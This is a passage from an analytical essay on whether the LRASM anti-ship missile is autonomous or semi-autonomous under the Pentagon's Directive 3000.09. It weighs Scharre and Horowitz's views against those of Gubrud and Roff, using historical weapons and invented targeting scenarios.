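Tan illustrates the problem with an example in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detects it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to seek cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Tan thinks this would arguably break the chain of human judgement behind the original selection. He adds that if the drones' attack then violated the laws of war, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the target was responsible.

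The same thing could easily happen at sea. Suppose a patrol aircraft reports five warships sailing together, and 20 minutes later a bomber fires LRASMs at them from 200 nautical miles away. The missiles take another 23 minutes to arrive. At 30 knots, each warship could by then be 21 nautical miles from the reported position, and two that sailed in opposite directions could be 43 nautical miles apart. The circle they could be in covers about 1,400 square nautical miles and, at the density used above, would also hold about five other ships.

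If the data link works, an operator can look at newer reports and select one of the scattered ships. If it doesn't, whether the missile counts as semi-autonomous depends on what the operator originally selected.

Perhaps the operator selected five particular ships, and each of them stays selected wherever it goes. This fits the wording of the directive, which requires an operator to have selected the target but doesn't require the group to stay together. The missile must then recognise those five ships, which may be easy if they are the only warships of their kind in the region. But if a destroyer of the same class from another flotilla has entered the circle, the missile would have to tell sister ships apart, and there is no public evidence that LRASM can. A missile that can't do this is in effect searching an area for a type of ship, and under the directive a type is not a specific target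 group.

Or perhaps the operator selected a formation, which ceased to exist when the ships dispersed. The directive's word "discrete" gives this reading some support, since ships mixed in with other traffic no longer form a distinct group. The missile would then have no valid target and should end its attack. This interpretation is more cautious, but it would let an enemy defeat the missile by scattering, so the Navy would have a strong reason to reject it.

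The view that the five ships stay selected seems more convincing, as long as the missile can recognise them. The set of targets doesn't change when a tanker sails in among them or a destroyer sails away. But on this view, one of two identical shots at scattered flotillas could count as semi-autonomous and the other as autonomous, depending on which other ships happened to be nearby. A crew firing on old information might not know which kind of shot it had taken.

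### The same missile under different orders

A weapon is autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets without further intervention, and semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only targets an operator has selected. The first definition depends on the weapon's abilities and the second on its intended use, so a missile could fit both.

LRASM may be such a missile. If its software would accept a description of a class of ship and an area to search, with no particular ship assigned, the missile would have the ability that the first definition describes, even if crews only ever fired it at individual ships. Nobody has published whether the software would accept such instructions.

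The Pentagon's rules exempt a semi-autonomous weapon from review if it has no mode "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Scharre explains that this wording, added in 2023, makes clear that a weapon with an autonomous mode must go through review even if it also has a semi-autonomous one. He names the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot air defence systems as weapons whose modes vary in autonomy. Because the exemption depends on intent, an unused autonomous capability in LRASM's software would not trigger review unless the Pentagon intended people to use it.

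Orders and training can keep a weapon semi-autonomous even if it is capable of acting alone. Tan cites the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. But an operator still has to approve each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Tan concludes that whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on the choice to let it act alone.

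Changing how people use a weapon can also turn it from semi-autonomous to autonomous. The Turkish company STM says its Kargu-2 drone is meant to strike under a human operator's control. A 2021 UN report described the drone being used in Libya against convoys and retreating forces without a data connection to an operator. This led some analysts to call it fully autonomous, which STM disputes.

Under the directive, commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions without specific approval. Ordering LRASM to attack any ship of a certain class in an area would therefore raise the question of whether senior review is required, even though the missile itself would be the same.

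The definition depends on how a weapon is intended to be used, so someone who took an LRASM apart could learn what it can do but couldn't tell whether it is semi-autonomous. The definition also doesn't say whose intention counts. Designers, the officials who approve a weapon and the commander who fires it could each intend a different use, and most of the evidence, such as training manuals and mission orders, is not public.

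On the public evidence, LRASM is semi-autonomous as the Navy and Lockheed Martin describe it, with a person assigning it a particular ship. How clearly an individual shot fits that label depends on how old the targeting cue is and what other ships are nearby.

### The update ordered in 2026

The Pentagon may already have changed these rules. President Trump signed a memorandum on artificial intelligence in national security on 5 June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as a relatively obscure document that had become central to a debate in Washington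 over military AI.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. No new version has come to light, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

The memorandum calls for the directive to keep pace with AI, support "deliberate adoption" of AI systems and respect the chain of command, but it doesn't ask for any particular change to the definitions. The directive's most important sentence for LRASM says that a type of target is not a specific target group. If the Pentagon removed that sentence, the Navy could perhaps fire the missile at a class of ship and still call it semi-autonomous. If the Pentagon instead spelled out the difficult cases, as Tan recommends, it might decide that a flotilla stops being a valid target once it has scattered. Some long-range shots with old cues would then need senior review.

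## If a person picks the ship, does the missile still decide?

The Pentagon's directive treats selecting a target and recognising it as separate steps. Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who have both worked on that policy, think the steps are separate and that LRASM is therefore semi-autonomous. Gubrud thinks they are no longer separate once the missile is out of contact. In 2014 and 2015, the two sides argued over whether the sailor's choice at launch is still the choice of target when software has to work out, perhaps an hour later, which ship the sailor meant. They hardly disagree about what the missile does.

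### The case that a person decides

Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, gave the general argument, and Scharre later applied it to LRASM in *Army of None*. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who decides to attack a particular target.
2. With LRASM, a person decides this at launch, by firing at a ship that someone has already found.
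3. After launch, the missile only finds that ship and confirms that it has the right one.
4. So LRASM is semi-autonomous.

Scharre and Horowitz separate three meanings of autonomy: how closely a person supervises a machine, how complex the machine is, and which task it does alone. A toaster and a landmine are both simple devices that work unsupervised, but the mine is more dangerous because of its task. For weapons, the task they care about is choosing the target. A missile can plan its own detours and interpret radar signals without becoming an autonomous weapon, as long as a person still chooses the target.

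The claim about launch depends on what counts as the weapon. Scharre counts the satellite, the launching ship or aircraft, and the person at the console as parts of it, along with the missile. On this view, the sailor in Lockheed Martin's video is still part of the system after losing contact with the missile, and the important moment is the launch, well before the software settles on ID:24.

Most of the disagreement is about the claim that the missile only confirms a target a person has picked. In *Army of None*, Scharre compares a homing missile to a dog that police send after one suspect, rather than a wild dog that picks its own victims. American pilots say they are going "maddog" when they fire the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, in a mode where its radar starts looking for a target only after launch. Scharre likens this to a mad dog in a meat locker, which goes after the first thing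 it sees, so the pilot has to take care that no friendly aircraft is there. LRASM is supposed to behave like the police dog in places where nobody can clear the area first, which depends on how well it recognises the chosen ship.

Scharre and Horowitz also avoid using the word "decision" for anything a weapon does, to keep out questions about machine intelligence and free will. If only people can decide, then by definition the missile doesn't. But their argument works without this rule, because it depends only on whether the person has chosen a specific target. The sailor in the video has, while someone who launches a weapon to attack whatever radars it finds has not. Scharre drops the rule in his book, where he describes autonomous weapons as choosing their targets.

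### The torpedo argument

During the Second World War, German submarines fired a torpedo called the Zaunkönig, or Wren. It ran straight for 400 metres, switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. The crew could not call it back, but they had found a ship and fired at it, so Scharre and Horowitz regard the homing device as a way of correcting the crew's aim.

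If LRASM is autonomous because it homes in on a ship with nobody supervising, then so was the Wren. Autonomous weapons would have existed for about 80 years, and the debate would be, in their words, "a lot of fuss for nothing". They conclude that any definition this broad must be wrong, since nearly everyone in the debate uses the term for something that mostly doesn't exist yet. Horowitz made the same point about homing weapons in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (2016). A decade later, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he told Schneider that nobody supervises or controls a fire-and-forget missile after launch, and that it is hard to discuss limits on military AI without accidentally including such weapons.

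The argument shows that militaries have long accepted weapons that nobody can supervise after launch, but not that they have accepted one that picks out a particular ship, as LRASM does. The Wren couldn't do that. It followed propeller noise from any vessel, and according to *Army of None*, two German submarines sank in the winter of 1943–44 when their own homing torpedoes circled back and hit them. The submarine's crew picked out the ship by aiming at it, but at long range LRASM's crew can only aim at a circle of sea, and software has to pick out the ship inside it.

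Scharre and Horowitz explain that homing weapons stay under human control because their seekers have a narrow view and little time to search, so the chosen target should be the only thing in sight. The directive's clause on missiles that lock on after launch sets much the same condition, and a long-range LRASM shot with an old cue fits both poorly. Scharre and Horowitz could answer that better recognition makes up for the wider search, which is true for any given shot. But better recognition also lets crews take shots that would have been pointless with a Wren, from much further away and on older information. These harder shots may offset some of the gain in accuracy.

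In *Army of None*, Scharre calls the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM) of the 1980s the first operational fully autonomous weapon, because it searched a wide area and attacked a Soviet ship if it found one. Yet Bryan McGrath, a retired Navy officer who had trained on TASM, told him that a helicopter or patrol aircraft first had to detect an enemy ship. The search then helped make up for the ship's movement during the missile's flight, an arrangement close to LRASM's.

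The clearest difference is that LRASM can tell ships apart much better. But Scharre writes that "it is freedom, not intelligence, that defines an autonomous weapon", and telling ships apart is a kind of intelligence. He could reply that recognition matters because it limits the missile to the ship someone chose. In that case, LRASM is semi-autonomous only to the extent that it recognises ships reliably, and its error rate is secret.

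### Gubrud's reply

Gubrud's argument starts at the other end of the flight:

1. When the missile reaches the target area, all it has to go on is sensor readings.
2. Judging that those readings come from the chosen ship means making a decision under uncertainty.
3. The person's choice therefore doesn't settle which ship the missile hits.
4. So a weapon that completes an attack without further human intervention is autonomous, even if a person named the target.

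Gubrud illustrates the problem with Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows on a wall and take them for real things. He writes that a shooter is in the same position, because the image in the sights might be the enemy, something else or a mirage. When the weapon is alone, the particular ship that a distant person selected has become an ideal, and "the robot can only take aim at shadows".

He uses "decision" to mean the software's step from a match score, which is never certain, to an attack. He sees nothing mysterious in the word, since engineers use it for programmed systems all the time without implying free will.

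Scharre and Horowitz can accept nearly all of this. Gubrud himself says that humans are in the cave too, so uncertainty alone can't mean that the missile decides. Someone who fires a rifle in a gusty wind doesn't fully settle what the bullet hits either, and nobody thinks the bullet decides. But the wind pushes the bullet the same way whoever is standing downrange, while LRASM attacks one ship and passes over another because of what its sensors pick up from each. In that limited sense, the missile does decide something, unlike the bullet.

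His conclusion rests more on a definition he calls "autonomy without mystery" than on the cave argument. Under this definition, a system that operates without further human intervention is autonomous. Doing what its users wanted doesn't make it semi-autonomous; "It just means it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)." The cave argument is meant to answer the objection that the sailor's choice at launch was all the intervention the attack needed.

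Gubrud also argues against letting the person's choice settle the matter. If a weapon is semi-autonomous whenever a human nominates the target, even the robot assassin in *The Terminator* might qualify, as long as a human had sent it. Scharre and Horowitz could accept this and say that such a robot would be dangerous for other reasons. They write that a weapon's mobility, the area it covers and its destructive power may matter as much as who selects the target.

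The film also illustrates the weak point in their account. The robot's orders are to kill one particular woman, but it has little more than her name and city, so it starts killing the women with that name in the phone book. LRASM could have the same problem if its information about the chosen ship also fits other ships.

### "Select" or "detect"?

Heather Roff, a scholar of the ethics of war, gave critics of the Pentagon's definitions their best-known phrase, "a distinction without difference", in the title of a 2015 Duck of Minerva blog post, *Autonomous or "Semi" Autonomous Weapons?* Roff wrote that LRASM "can select its own target amongst a group of potentially valid targets", and that it was unclear how, or by whom, the decision was made. The public evidence about the 2013 test doesn't support the claim that the missile selected its own target, since the testers had specified which ship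 the missile should hit.

Her broader objection doesn't depend on LRASM. She asked whether the "operator" in the definition was the airman who pushes the button, the commander who orders it, or even the programmer who chose the data on which the software learned to recognise targets. If the programmer counts, then an operator has selected every target, and a military can call any weapon semi-autonomous. The 2023 directive makes clear that the operator is a person, but that doesn't rule out the programmer. The objection has less force against Scharre and Horowitz, who require someone to have decided on the specific target, which a programmer who labels pictures of cruisers years earlier hasn't done.

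Roff also questioned the verb "select." "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" she asked in an interview with Conn (2016), *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons*. In *Distinguishing autonomous from automatic weapons*, Roff (2016) considered what "select" could mean. If it only means sensing a target, then torpedoes, cruise missiles and sea mines all select their targets, and hardly any government would agree to call them autonomous. If it means scanning an area for a signal that fits stored criteria, then the weapon is searching for something a person has already selected, and Roff calls that kind of weapon automatic.

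This is a considerable retreat from "a distinction without difference". Roff now reserved "autonomous" for weapons that can learn and change their sub-goals while deployed. By that standard, LRASM would be a sophisticated automatic weapon. The machine learning reported for the C-3 version would change this only if the missile kept learning in flight and could revise its own sub-goals. In a lecture at Oxford, Roff came even closer to Scharre's view. She said that a weapon someone directs to attack target X must be able to detect X on arrival, and she distinguished detecting X from selecting it.

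"Detect" and "select" leave out recognition, the step that causes the trouble. In the video, the software recognizes ID:24 as the cruiser the sailor chose. This is more than detection, because the software singles out one object from several, but less than selection, because the sailor has already decided which ship to look for.

The table applies the three definitions to the same weapons. Some entries are inferences, since the writers didn't discuss every case.

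| Weapon | Scharre and Horowitz | Gubrud | Roff in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wren torpedo fired at a ship | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous | Automatic |
| LRASM fired at one assigned ship | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous | Automatic |
| A missile sent to find any ship of a certain type | Autonomous | Autonomous | Automatic |
| A weapon that changes its own sub-goals on a mission | Depends on who picks the target | Autonomous | Autonomous |

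Only Scharre and Horowitz put the second and third rows in different categories, because they distinguish between assigning LRASM one ship and giving it a type of ship to look for. Under Gubrud's definition, the answer is the same in every row.

### When the missile hits the wrong ship

Suppose the sailor fires at the cruiser and the missile hits a destroyer. Scharre and Horowitz would treat this as an error in carrying out a human choice, while Gubrud would say the missile's own decision sent it to a ship that nobody chose.

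In Gubrud's favour, the software does the same thing whether it is right or wrong. It scores the objects, finds one above the threshold and attacks. If it is choosing when it attacks the destroyer, it must also be choosing when it attacks the cruiser. But one could equally argue that if the software is only following an instruction when it finds the cruiser, it is following the same instruction, badly, when it finds the destroyer. Nobody says that the German torpedoes chose to sink their own submarines, or that a courier who misreads a house number has chosen a new recipient for the parcel.

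The courier's case is different if the address is "the house with the green door" and the street has three such houses. The sender had one house in mind, but the courier can't tell which, so the courier's route or a guess determines who gets the parcel. If the missile had enough information to identify the right ship, a mistaken match is plainly an error in execution. If the information fitted two ships equally well, the sailor still chose one of them, but the missile had no information that distinguished it from the other.

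In an invented example, the search area holds a cruiser and a destroyer. When the sailor picks the cruiser, the missile hits it in 90 shots out of 100 and hits the destroyer in 4. When the sailor picks the destroyer, the numbers are reversed. Picking the cruiser instead of the destroyer thus raises the cruiser's chance of being hit from 4% to 90%. If the other ship is instead the cruiser's sister ship, and the missile can't tell the two apart, each has about a 47% chance of being hit whichever one the sailor picks. The sailor makes the same decision as before, but it no longer affects which ship the missile hits.

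Scharre and Horowitz's definition depends on whether a person made the decision. It doesn't measure how much difference the decision made, which is what worries Gubrud. The decision can matter again if the missile has a fresh cue showing where the right ship must be, or sensors good enough to tell sister ships apart.

Another way to test the two views is to replace the software with a person. In this version, a captain orders the crew to sink a cruiser, but a lookout mistakes a tanker for it and the crew fires. Most people would say the captain chose the cruiser and the lookout misidentified the tanker. It would be odd to say the lookout selected the tanker for attack, but natural to say the lookout decided the tanker was the cruiser.

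"Decide" can mean choosing to attack a ship, as a captain does, or judging that a ship is the one to be attacked, as a lookout does. Scharre and Horowitz mean the first and Gubrud often means the second, so they are sometimes arguing about different things. LRASM's software does the lookout's job. That supports Scharre and Horowitz on who chose the target, because a lookout who identifies the wrong ship still hasn't made the captain's decision.

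The comparison also supports Gubrud's position, because a lookout can tell the captain that he isn't sure, or that the ship looks like a cruiser but is flying a neutral flag, and the captain can then hold fire. With the data link gone, LRASM can't report an uncertain identification to anyone, and any score above the threshold leads directly to an attack. A crew that fires the missile into a jammed area gives up the chance to hear such a report and call off the attack, even if the software identifies ships better than any lookout could.

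Both sides hold people responsible for the result. "You can't offload your moral obligation to a non-moral agent," Roff told Conn. Horowitz told Schneider that the law requires human responsibility for the use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous system. In practice, it may be hard to find anyone to blame for a wrong match. Horowitz notes that when an American Patriot battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003, nobody was held personally accountable for the malfunction.

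### A decision that gets older in flight

Scharre is more worried about delay than his definition suggests. In C4ISRNET's *Five questions on autonomous weapons and the future of war*, he said that the risk of something changing grows with the time between a person's authorisation and the strike. He called this the War of 1812 problem. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Europe, because the news had not arrived.

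He estimated the gap for a modern cruise missile at perhaps 90 minutes. LRASM's flights in the earlier examples are shorter, at 23 to 57 minutes, but the information behind the decision may already be old at launch.

Better sensors can help the missile find a ship that has moved in that time, but they don't help if the reason for the attack has disappeared. C4ISRNET quotes Scharre's examples that civilians may have entered the area, a target may have surrendered, or the war may have ended. Even an LRASM that recognised ships perfectly would still hit its intended cruiser an hour after a ceasefire. When Scharre says the missile confirms the target, he means it confirms the ship's identity. No public statement indicates that it also checks whether there is still a reason to sink the ship.

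Roff had raised a related objection in Duck of Minerva. She wrote that a military object isn't always a permissible target, and that nothing in the weapons of the time seemed to check whether destroying it would still bring a military advantage.

So a longer gap weakens the human decision but doesn't transfer it to the missile. If a ceasefire begins while LRASM is in the air, its software has no way to consider whether the attack should continue, so the earlier human decision takes effect in circumstances that the person who made it didn't foresee. The same could happen with an unguided rocket if it flew for long enough, so this loss of control has little to do with how sophisticated the weapon is.

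The gap between launch and impact has no obvious cut-off point. Scharre and Horowitz mention that some cruise missiles fly for several hours, but still treat them as carrying out human decisions. Horowitz sees little ethical difference between an autonomous munition, a semi-autonomous one and arguably even a bullet, because a person launches each with presumably sufficient information. But he adds that a cruise missile that could loiter for days "could raise other questions". Based on its published ranges, LRASM flies for an hour at most, far less than that. The weaker part of his argument, when applied to LRASM, is the assumption of sufficient information, because the missile is designed to work with less.

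A data link shortens the gap between the human decision and impact more effectively than speed or better software. If people can communicate with the missile until ten minutes before impact, their decision is at most ten minutes old when it hits, however far it has flown. In *Army of None*, McGrath told Scharre, "You've got to talk to the missile," and said a link was the feature he most wanted in a future missile.

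### A definition that covers almost everything

Gubrud's definition includes the Wren, the Harpoon, the AMRAAM and every other missile that finds its target after launch. He accepts this and says governments must acknowledge many important existing weapons as autonomous. He answers the torpedo argument by saying that "the fuss is not about the past, it is about the future".

Scharre and Horowitz object that rules based on a definition this wide would ban weapons that armed forces have used for decades. That would be a serious problem if Gubrud wanted to ban everything he calls autonomous, but he doesn't. Gubrud proposes a treaty that starts from the wide definition and then lists classes to treat differently:

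- Landmines and missiles that guide themselves to fixed coordinates could be left out, because other treaties have dealt with them.
- Automated defences against incoming munitions could stay, under human supervision and with limits on their range.
- "Nearly autonomous" weapons, which need only a person's go-ahead, would have to meet standards for human control.
- "Hunter-killer" weapons should be banned outright. His examples are LRASM and the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small cruise missile for hunting tanks and other targets that the Pentagon cancelled in 2005.

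If governments insisted on keeping some hunter-killers, he would limit their numbers and capabilities. He would never let an autonomous weapon look for a general class of target or rank targets according to the situation.

With this list, the wording of each class, much more than the definition, separates the weapons that worry Gubrud from the rest, and the old argument arises again over that wording. The Harpoon also finds and attacks its target with nobody intervening, yet it isn't among his examples of weapons to exempt or ban. To keep the Harpoon and ban LRASM, negotiators would need a rule about how wide an area a missile may search or whether it may pick one ship out of several. Scharre and Horowitz similarly use the width of the search to separate homing weapons from autonomous ones.

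Such a ban could also remove the more discriminating of the two missiles, since a Harpoon is more likely than LRASM to mistake a freighter for its target if both ships are in view. But Gubrud's main concern is an arms race in which each generation of weapons makes more complicated decisions while governments keep describing them as tools that carry out human intentions. He told Etopia News (2015) that this race had already begun and consisted "almost entirely" of weapons that fit the Pentagon's definition of semi-autonomous. He also criticised campaigners who saved their objections for the killer robots of the future, arguing that nobody would know how to define such robots by the time they arrived.

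Gubrud's prediction about where LRASM leads could be right even if Scharre is right about LRASM itself. It would be a stronger reason for a ban if Gubrud could show that a missile with one assigned ship makes the next step easier to take. He offers some reason to think so, since the directive leaves open whether an operator may specify a target by name, type, location or behaviour. He suspects that looser specifications will be allowed as recognition improves. The 2023 directive ruled out specifying a target by type, which counts against his prediction so far.

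### Words and control

Clearer words would settle some of the dispute. Scharre and Horowitz suggested "human-targeted" and "self-targeted" as alternatives to "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous". Gubrud could agree that the LRASM in the video is human-targeted, at least in the sense that a person named the ship. Scharre and Horowitz already agree that the missile finishes the attack without further intervention, which is all Gubrud means by autonomous. The quarrel over whether the software "decides" is also mostly about words, because the sailor decides to attack the cruiser and the software decides that ID:24 is the cruiser.

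The label still matters in practice because the Pentagon's senior review depends on it, and a treaty might too. Gubrud asked DARPA officials in December 2013 whether LRASM was autonomous, and they didn't answer. Lockheed Martin had not answered the same question from Etopia News by March 2015.

Other disagreements would remain whatever terms people used. Roff raised one in Duck of Minerva by asking how accurate a weapon must be before it can fire without checking with a person: 50%, 80% or 99%. None of the definitions contains a figure. Scharre told C4ISRNET that weapons with less freedom in time, area and range of targets will be more acceptable, but he gave no limits either. Two people could agree that LRASM is semi-autonomous and still disagree about whether a crew should fire it on a cue that is half an hour old.

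The sharpest disagreement is over whether a person must check the ship before the missile hits it. Gubrud would require an accountable operator to take a deliberate action whenever a weapon he calls nearly autonomous matches its sensor data to the selected target. An encrypted record would let others verify that the operator had done so. Scharre and Horowitz consider the decision at launch enough to make the attack a human choice.

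An LRASM that had to wait for such approval would need a working link at the end of its flight and some way to send back what its sensors had found. If an enemy jammed the link, the missile would have to break off, so any fleet able to jam it could protect itself without shooting anything down. The Navy would then have lost the main thing it wanted from the missile.

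## What change would make it an autonomous weapon?

LRASM counts as semi-autonomous because people order it to attack one particular ship. The same missile could perhaps carry out a much less specific order. If the order were unspecific enough, the missile would count as autonomous under the Pentagon's rules, with no change to its hardware.

### Four orders for the same missile

Suppose a bomber fires from 200 nautical miles away on a cue that is 30 minutes old, so the search area covers about 2,200 square nautical miles. Suppose also that eight enemy warships are in the area. A patrol aircraft has reported five of them, a cruiser and four destroyers sailing as a group. Nobody on the American side knows about the other three, a second cruiser of the same class and two frigates.

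| Order | Ships the missile may attack | Label under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| This tracked cruiser | 1 | Semi-autonomous |
| Any ship of this particular group | 5 | Semi-autonomous |
| Any cruiser of this class in this area | 2 | Autonomous |
| Any enemy warship in this area | 8 | Autonomous |

The Pentagon draws the line between the group order and the class order, because the directive's definition of a specific target group excludes a class or type of target. The line doesn't depend on how many ships are at risk, since the group order exposes five ships to attack and the class order only two.

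The missile would become an autonomous weapon if its list of permitted targets were no longer complete at launch. When the operator names a particular cruiser or group of ships, the missile is not permitted to attack an unreported cruiser, however well it matches the target. If the operator named only a class of ship, the missile would be permitted to attack a ship that nobody knew was there, including one that sailed into the area after launch.

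Robert Work, the Pentagon's second-in-command from 2014 to 2017, wrote in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that a person chooses the target or target group before activating a semi-autonomous weapon. An autonomous weapon, he wrote, selects its target after a person activates it.

The group order already has a counterpart on land. Work describes an American bomb, used in Iraq in 2003, that releases 40 small warheads, called skeets, over a group of armoured vehicles. Each skeet picks its own vehicle using laser and infrared sensors. The Pentagon considers the bomb semi-autonomous, but some readers of the directive object that nobody selected the individual vehicles. Work answers that the definition explicitly allows an operator to select a group, and that the weapon may then destroy any target within it.

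But the skeets attack within seconds of their release, over an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet, so the group has little time to change. A flotilla can spread out and mix with other ships throughout LRASM's flight, so the same kind of order is less precise at sea.

The class order is the contested one, partly because it can amount to an order to attack one ship. If the enemy has only one cruiser of that class at sea, both orders send the missile after the same ship with the same stored description. And when the cue is old, an order to attack one cruiser may give the missile little information beyond a class and an area. In such cases the two orders differ in what the operator knew and intended, but the data stored on the missile may be the same.

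The argument for still counting a missile as autonomous when it is ordered to attack a class of ship is that ships of one class can belong to several navies. Pakistan, for example, operates four frigates built to a close export version of China's Type 054A design. A missile ordered to attack any Type 054A in part of the Indian Ocean might hit a Pakistani frigate even if Pakistan had no part in the war. An operator who selects one reported ship at least has a chance to find out whose it is.

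If the order is to attack any enemy warship in an area, no operator has selected a ship or a group, and the missile has to identify which ships are warships and which of those are hostile. Scharre and Gubrud would both call the missile autonomous under that order, although Gubrud would call it autonomous under all four.

### Search area, waiting time and knowledge at launch

An order also sets where a missile may search and for how long, and the people who give it can know a lot or almost nothing about what is there. Four other weapons help show which of these factors matters in classifying a weapon as semi-autonomous or autonomous.

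According to Work, crews fired the anti-ship Tomahawk, or TASM, along a bearing to an enemy ship, with only an estimate of the distance. If its radar found nothing at the end of the flight, the missile flew a search pattern over the area that the ship could have reached at full speed since launch.

Like Scharre, Work counts TASM as autonomous. But it looks semi-autonomous by Work's own test of sequence, since someone chose an enemy ship before launching the missile. He may have classified it by its search, or by its radar, which could hardly distinguish the chosen ship from any other. Either way, a search pattern can't be enough to make a weapon autonomous under the directive, because LRASM searches the same kind of area and the Pentagon calls it semi-autonomous.

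The Navy withdrew TASM in the early 1990s without ever using it in combat, and accounts of the reason differ. One explanation is that it was hard to be sure, at such distances, that the missile would hit the right ship. Another is that the Cold War had ended, so the Soviet fleet was no longer the main threat and the Navy wanted more Tomahawks for targets on land. Both could be true, and the conversion of the missiles to land attack fits both. But only the first would suggest that the Navy found this kind of search too risky.

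Israel's Harpy, a small drone with a warhead, waits for a target by flying over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, Harpy can stay in the air for about two and a half hours, compared with a few minutes for HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. Crews usually fire HARM at a radar they have already detected, whereas Harpy can attack one that was not transmitting at launch and that nobody knew about.

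Waiting alone doesn't make Harpy autonomous. An LRASM that circled until its assigned cruiser switched its radar back on would still be pursuing a ship that a person had chosen. A long wait gives other ships time to enter the area, and the danger depends on which vessels might arrive. Work describes CAPTOR, an American mine of 1979 that waited in deep water for the sound of a Soviet submarine and then released a torpedo. It ignored surface ships, no civilian traffic passed at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were. Work considers the risk of a mistake extremely low, even though the mine selected its own target. The directive doesn't cover mines, so CAPTOR has no official classification.

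Britain's Brimstone is the closest of these weapons to the class order. It carries a small radar that can recognise armoured vehicles, and the crew can confine its attacks to a box on the ground. If the crew draws the box around a column of tanks it has seen, the tanks are arguably a specific group. The same missile, without any modification, would be searching for a class if the crew drew the box where there might be tanks.

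Britain added a laser seeker to Brimstone so that a person could mark a single vehicle, because the rules for operations in Afghanistan required someone to identify each target. The change moved Brimstone from orders to attack a class of target towards orders to attack an individual one. Critics of LRASM worry about a change in the opposite direction.

The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, went furthest toward autonomy, because it searched for targets whose positions nobody knew. The Pentagon developed it after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile missile launchers that hid, fired and moved away. According to Work, it could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it, because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high and would grow as the search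 got wider or longer. A data link would have let people intervene, but it would have cost more and given an enemy something to attack. Gubrud adds that there were doubts about the weapon's legality.

| Weapon | Target description | Search area | Time | What people know at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRASM with an assigned ship | One ship | Where the ship could have gone, about 400 square nautical miles for a 200-mile shot with a fresh cue | 23 minutes of flight | The ship's identity and a recent position |
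| TASM | One ship, which its radar could hardly tell from others | Where the ship could have gone | About 20 minutes of searching in a 1976 test | A bearing and an estimated distance |
| Brimstone in area mode | Armoured vehicles | A box the crew sets | Around a minute | That tanks are in the box, or only that they may be |
| LOCAAS | Types of target in its library | 62 square miles (47 square nautical miles) at full range | Until it reached a set limit or ran out of fuel | That launchers are probably somewhere in the area |
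| Harpy | Types of enemy radar | A region up to hundreds of kilometres across | About two and a half hours | That air defences may be in the region |

Search area is a poor guide to the label, because a weapon labeled semi-autonomous can search a larger area than one labeled autonomous. The 62 square miles that worried the Pentagon in LOCAAS is slightly less than the area a target can reach during a full-range Harpoon shot, and about a ninth of the area it can reach during a 200-mile LRASM shot with a fresh cue. Comparing areas alone overstates LRASM's danger relative to LOCAAS, since open sea usually holds fewer things to hit by mistake than land does.

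The label "semi-autonomous" or "autonomous" corresponds much more closely to what people know at launch. People can select a particular ship if they know of it, but if they know only that launchers are probably in the area, they can select only a type of target.

### Could LRASM cross the line without new hardware?

Changing the missile's orders would probably be enough to make it an autonomous weapon, at least against ships that are transmitting. In Lockheed Martin's video, the software seems to check where an object is and what it looks like to the sensors. If the real missile works this way, an order to attack one cruiser contains the area the cruiser could have reached and a description of its signals and shape. Someone could turn this into an order to attack any ship of that class by replacing the area with a fixed box and letting the missile attack the first match inside it. Adding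 descriptions of every other class of enemy warship would produce the loosest of the four orders, which allows an attack on any enemy warship in the box.

This is an inference, because nobody has published the format of LRASM's mission data. If the designers made the software reject any order without an assigned ship, the change would require new software but not a new missile.

The missile's existing sensors could, in principle, search a wide area. From 3,000 metres up, the missile has a line of sight to ships' radars about 245 km away. A circle with that radius covers about 55,000 square nautical miles, more than a hundred times the search area for a 200-mile shot with a fresh cue. The radar-detecting sensor may not be sensitive enough to pick up every radar at that distance. A ship that keeps its radars off would be much harder to find, because the infrared seeker has to get closer.

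The software and stored data also change regularly. Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy F-35C Completes First LRASM Flight Tests* (2026) reports that every AGM-158C has now received the 1.1 upgrade, so the Navy has shown that it can update its whole stock after delivery. BAE's 2026 upgrade to the radio-frequency sensor's software was smaller. In a press release published by Naval News as *BAE Systems accelerates delivery of advanced LRASM missile sensors* (2026), the company promises "improved capabilities" but doesn't name them. They could be better resistance to jamming or a better way of telling ships apart. There is no sign that BAE loosened the rules for choosing a target, and those rules may not be stored in its sensor.

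### The C-3 version and its "AI"

The next version, C-3, involves larger changes. DOT&E lists a longer range, along with the beyond-line-of-sight link and the better threat target library. Navy budget papers quoted in The War Zone's *Land Attack Capability Axed On AGM-158C LRASM Anti-Ship Missile* (2024) also mention better survivability and new software in the programming language C++. Lockheed Martin advertises an updated sensor package.

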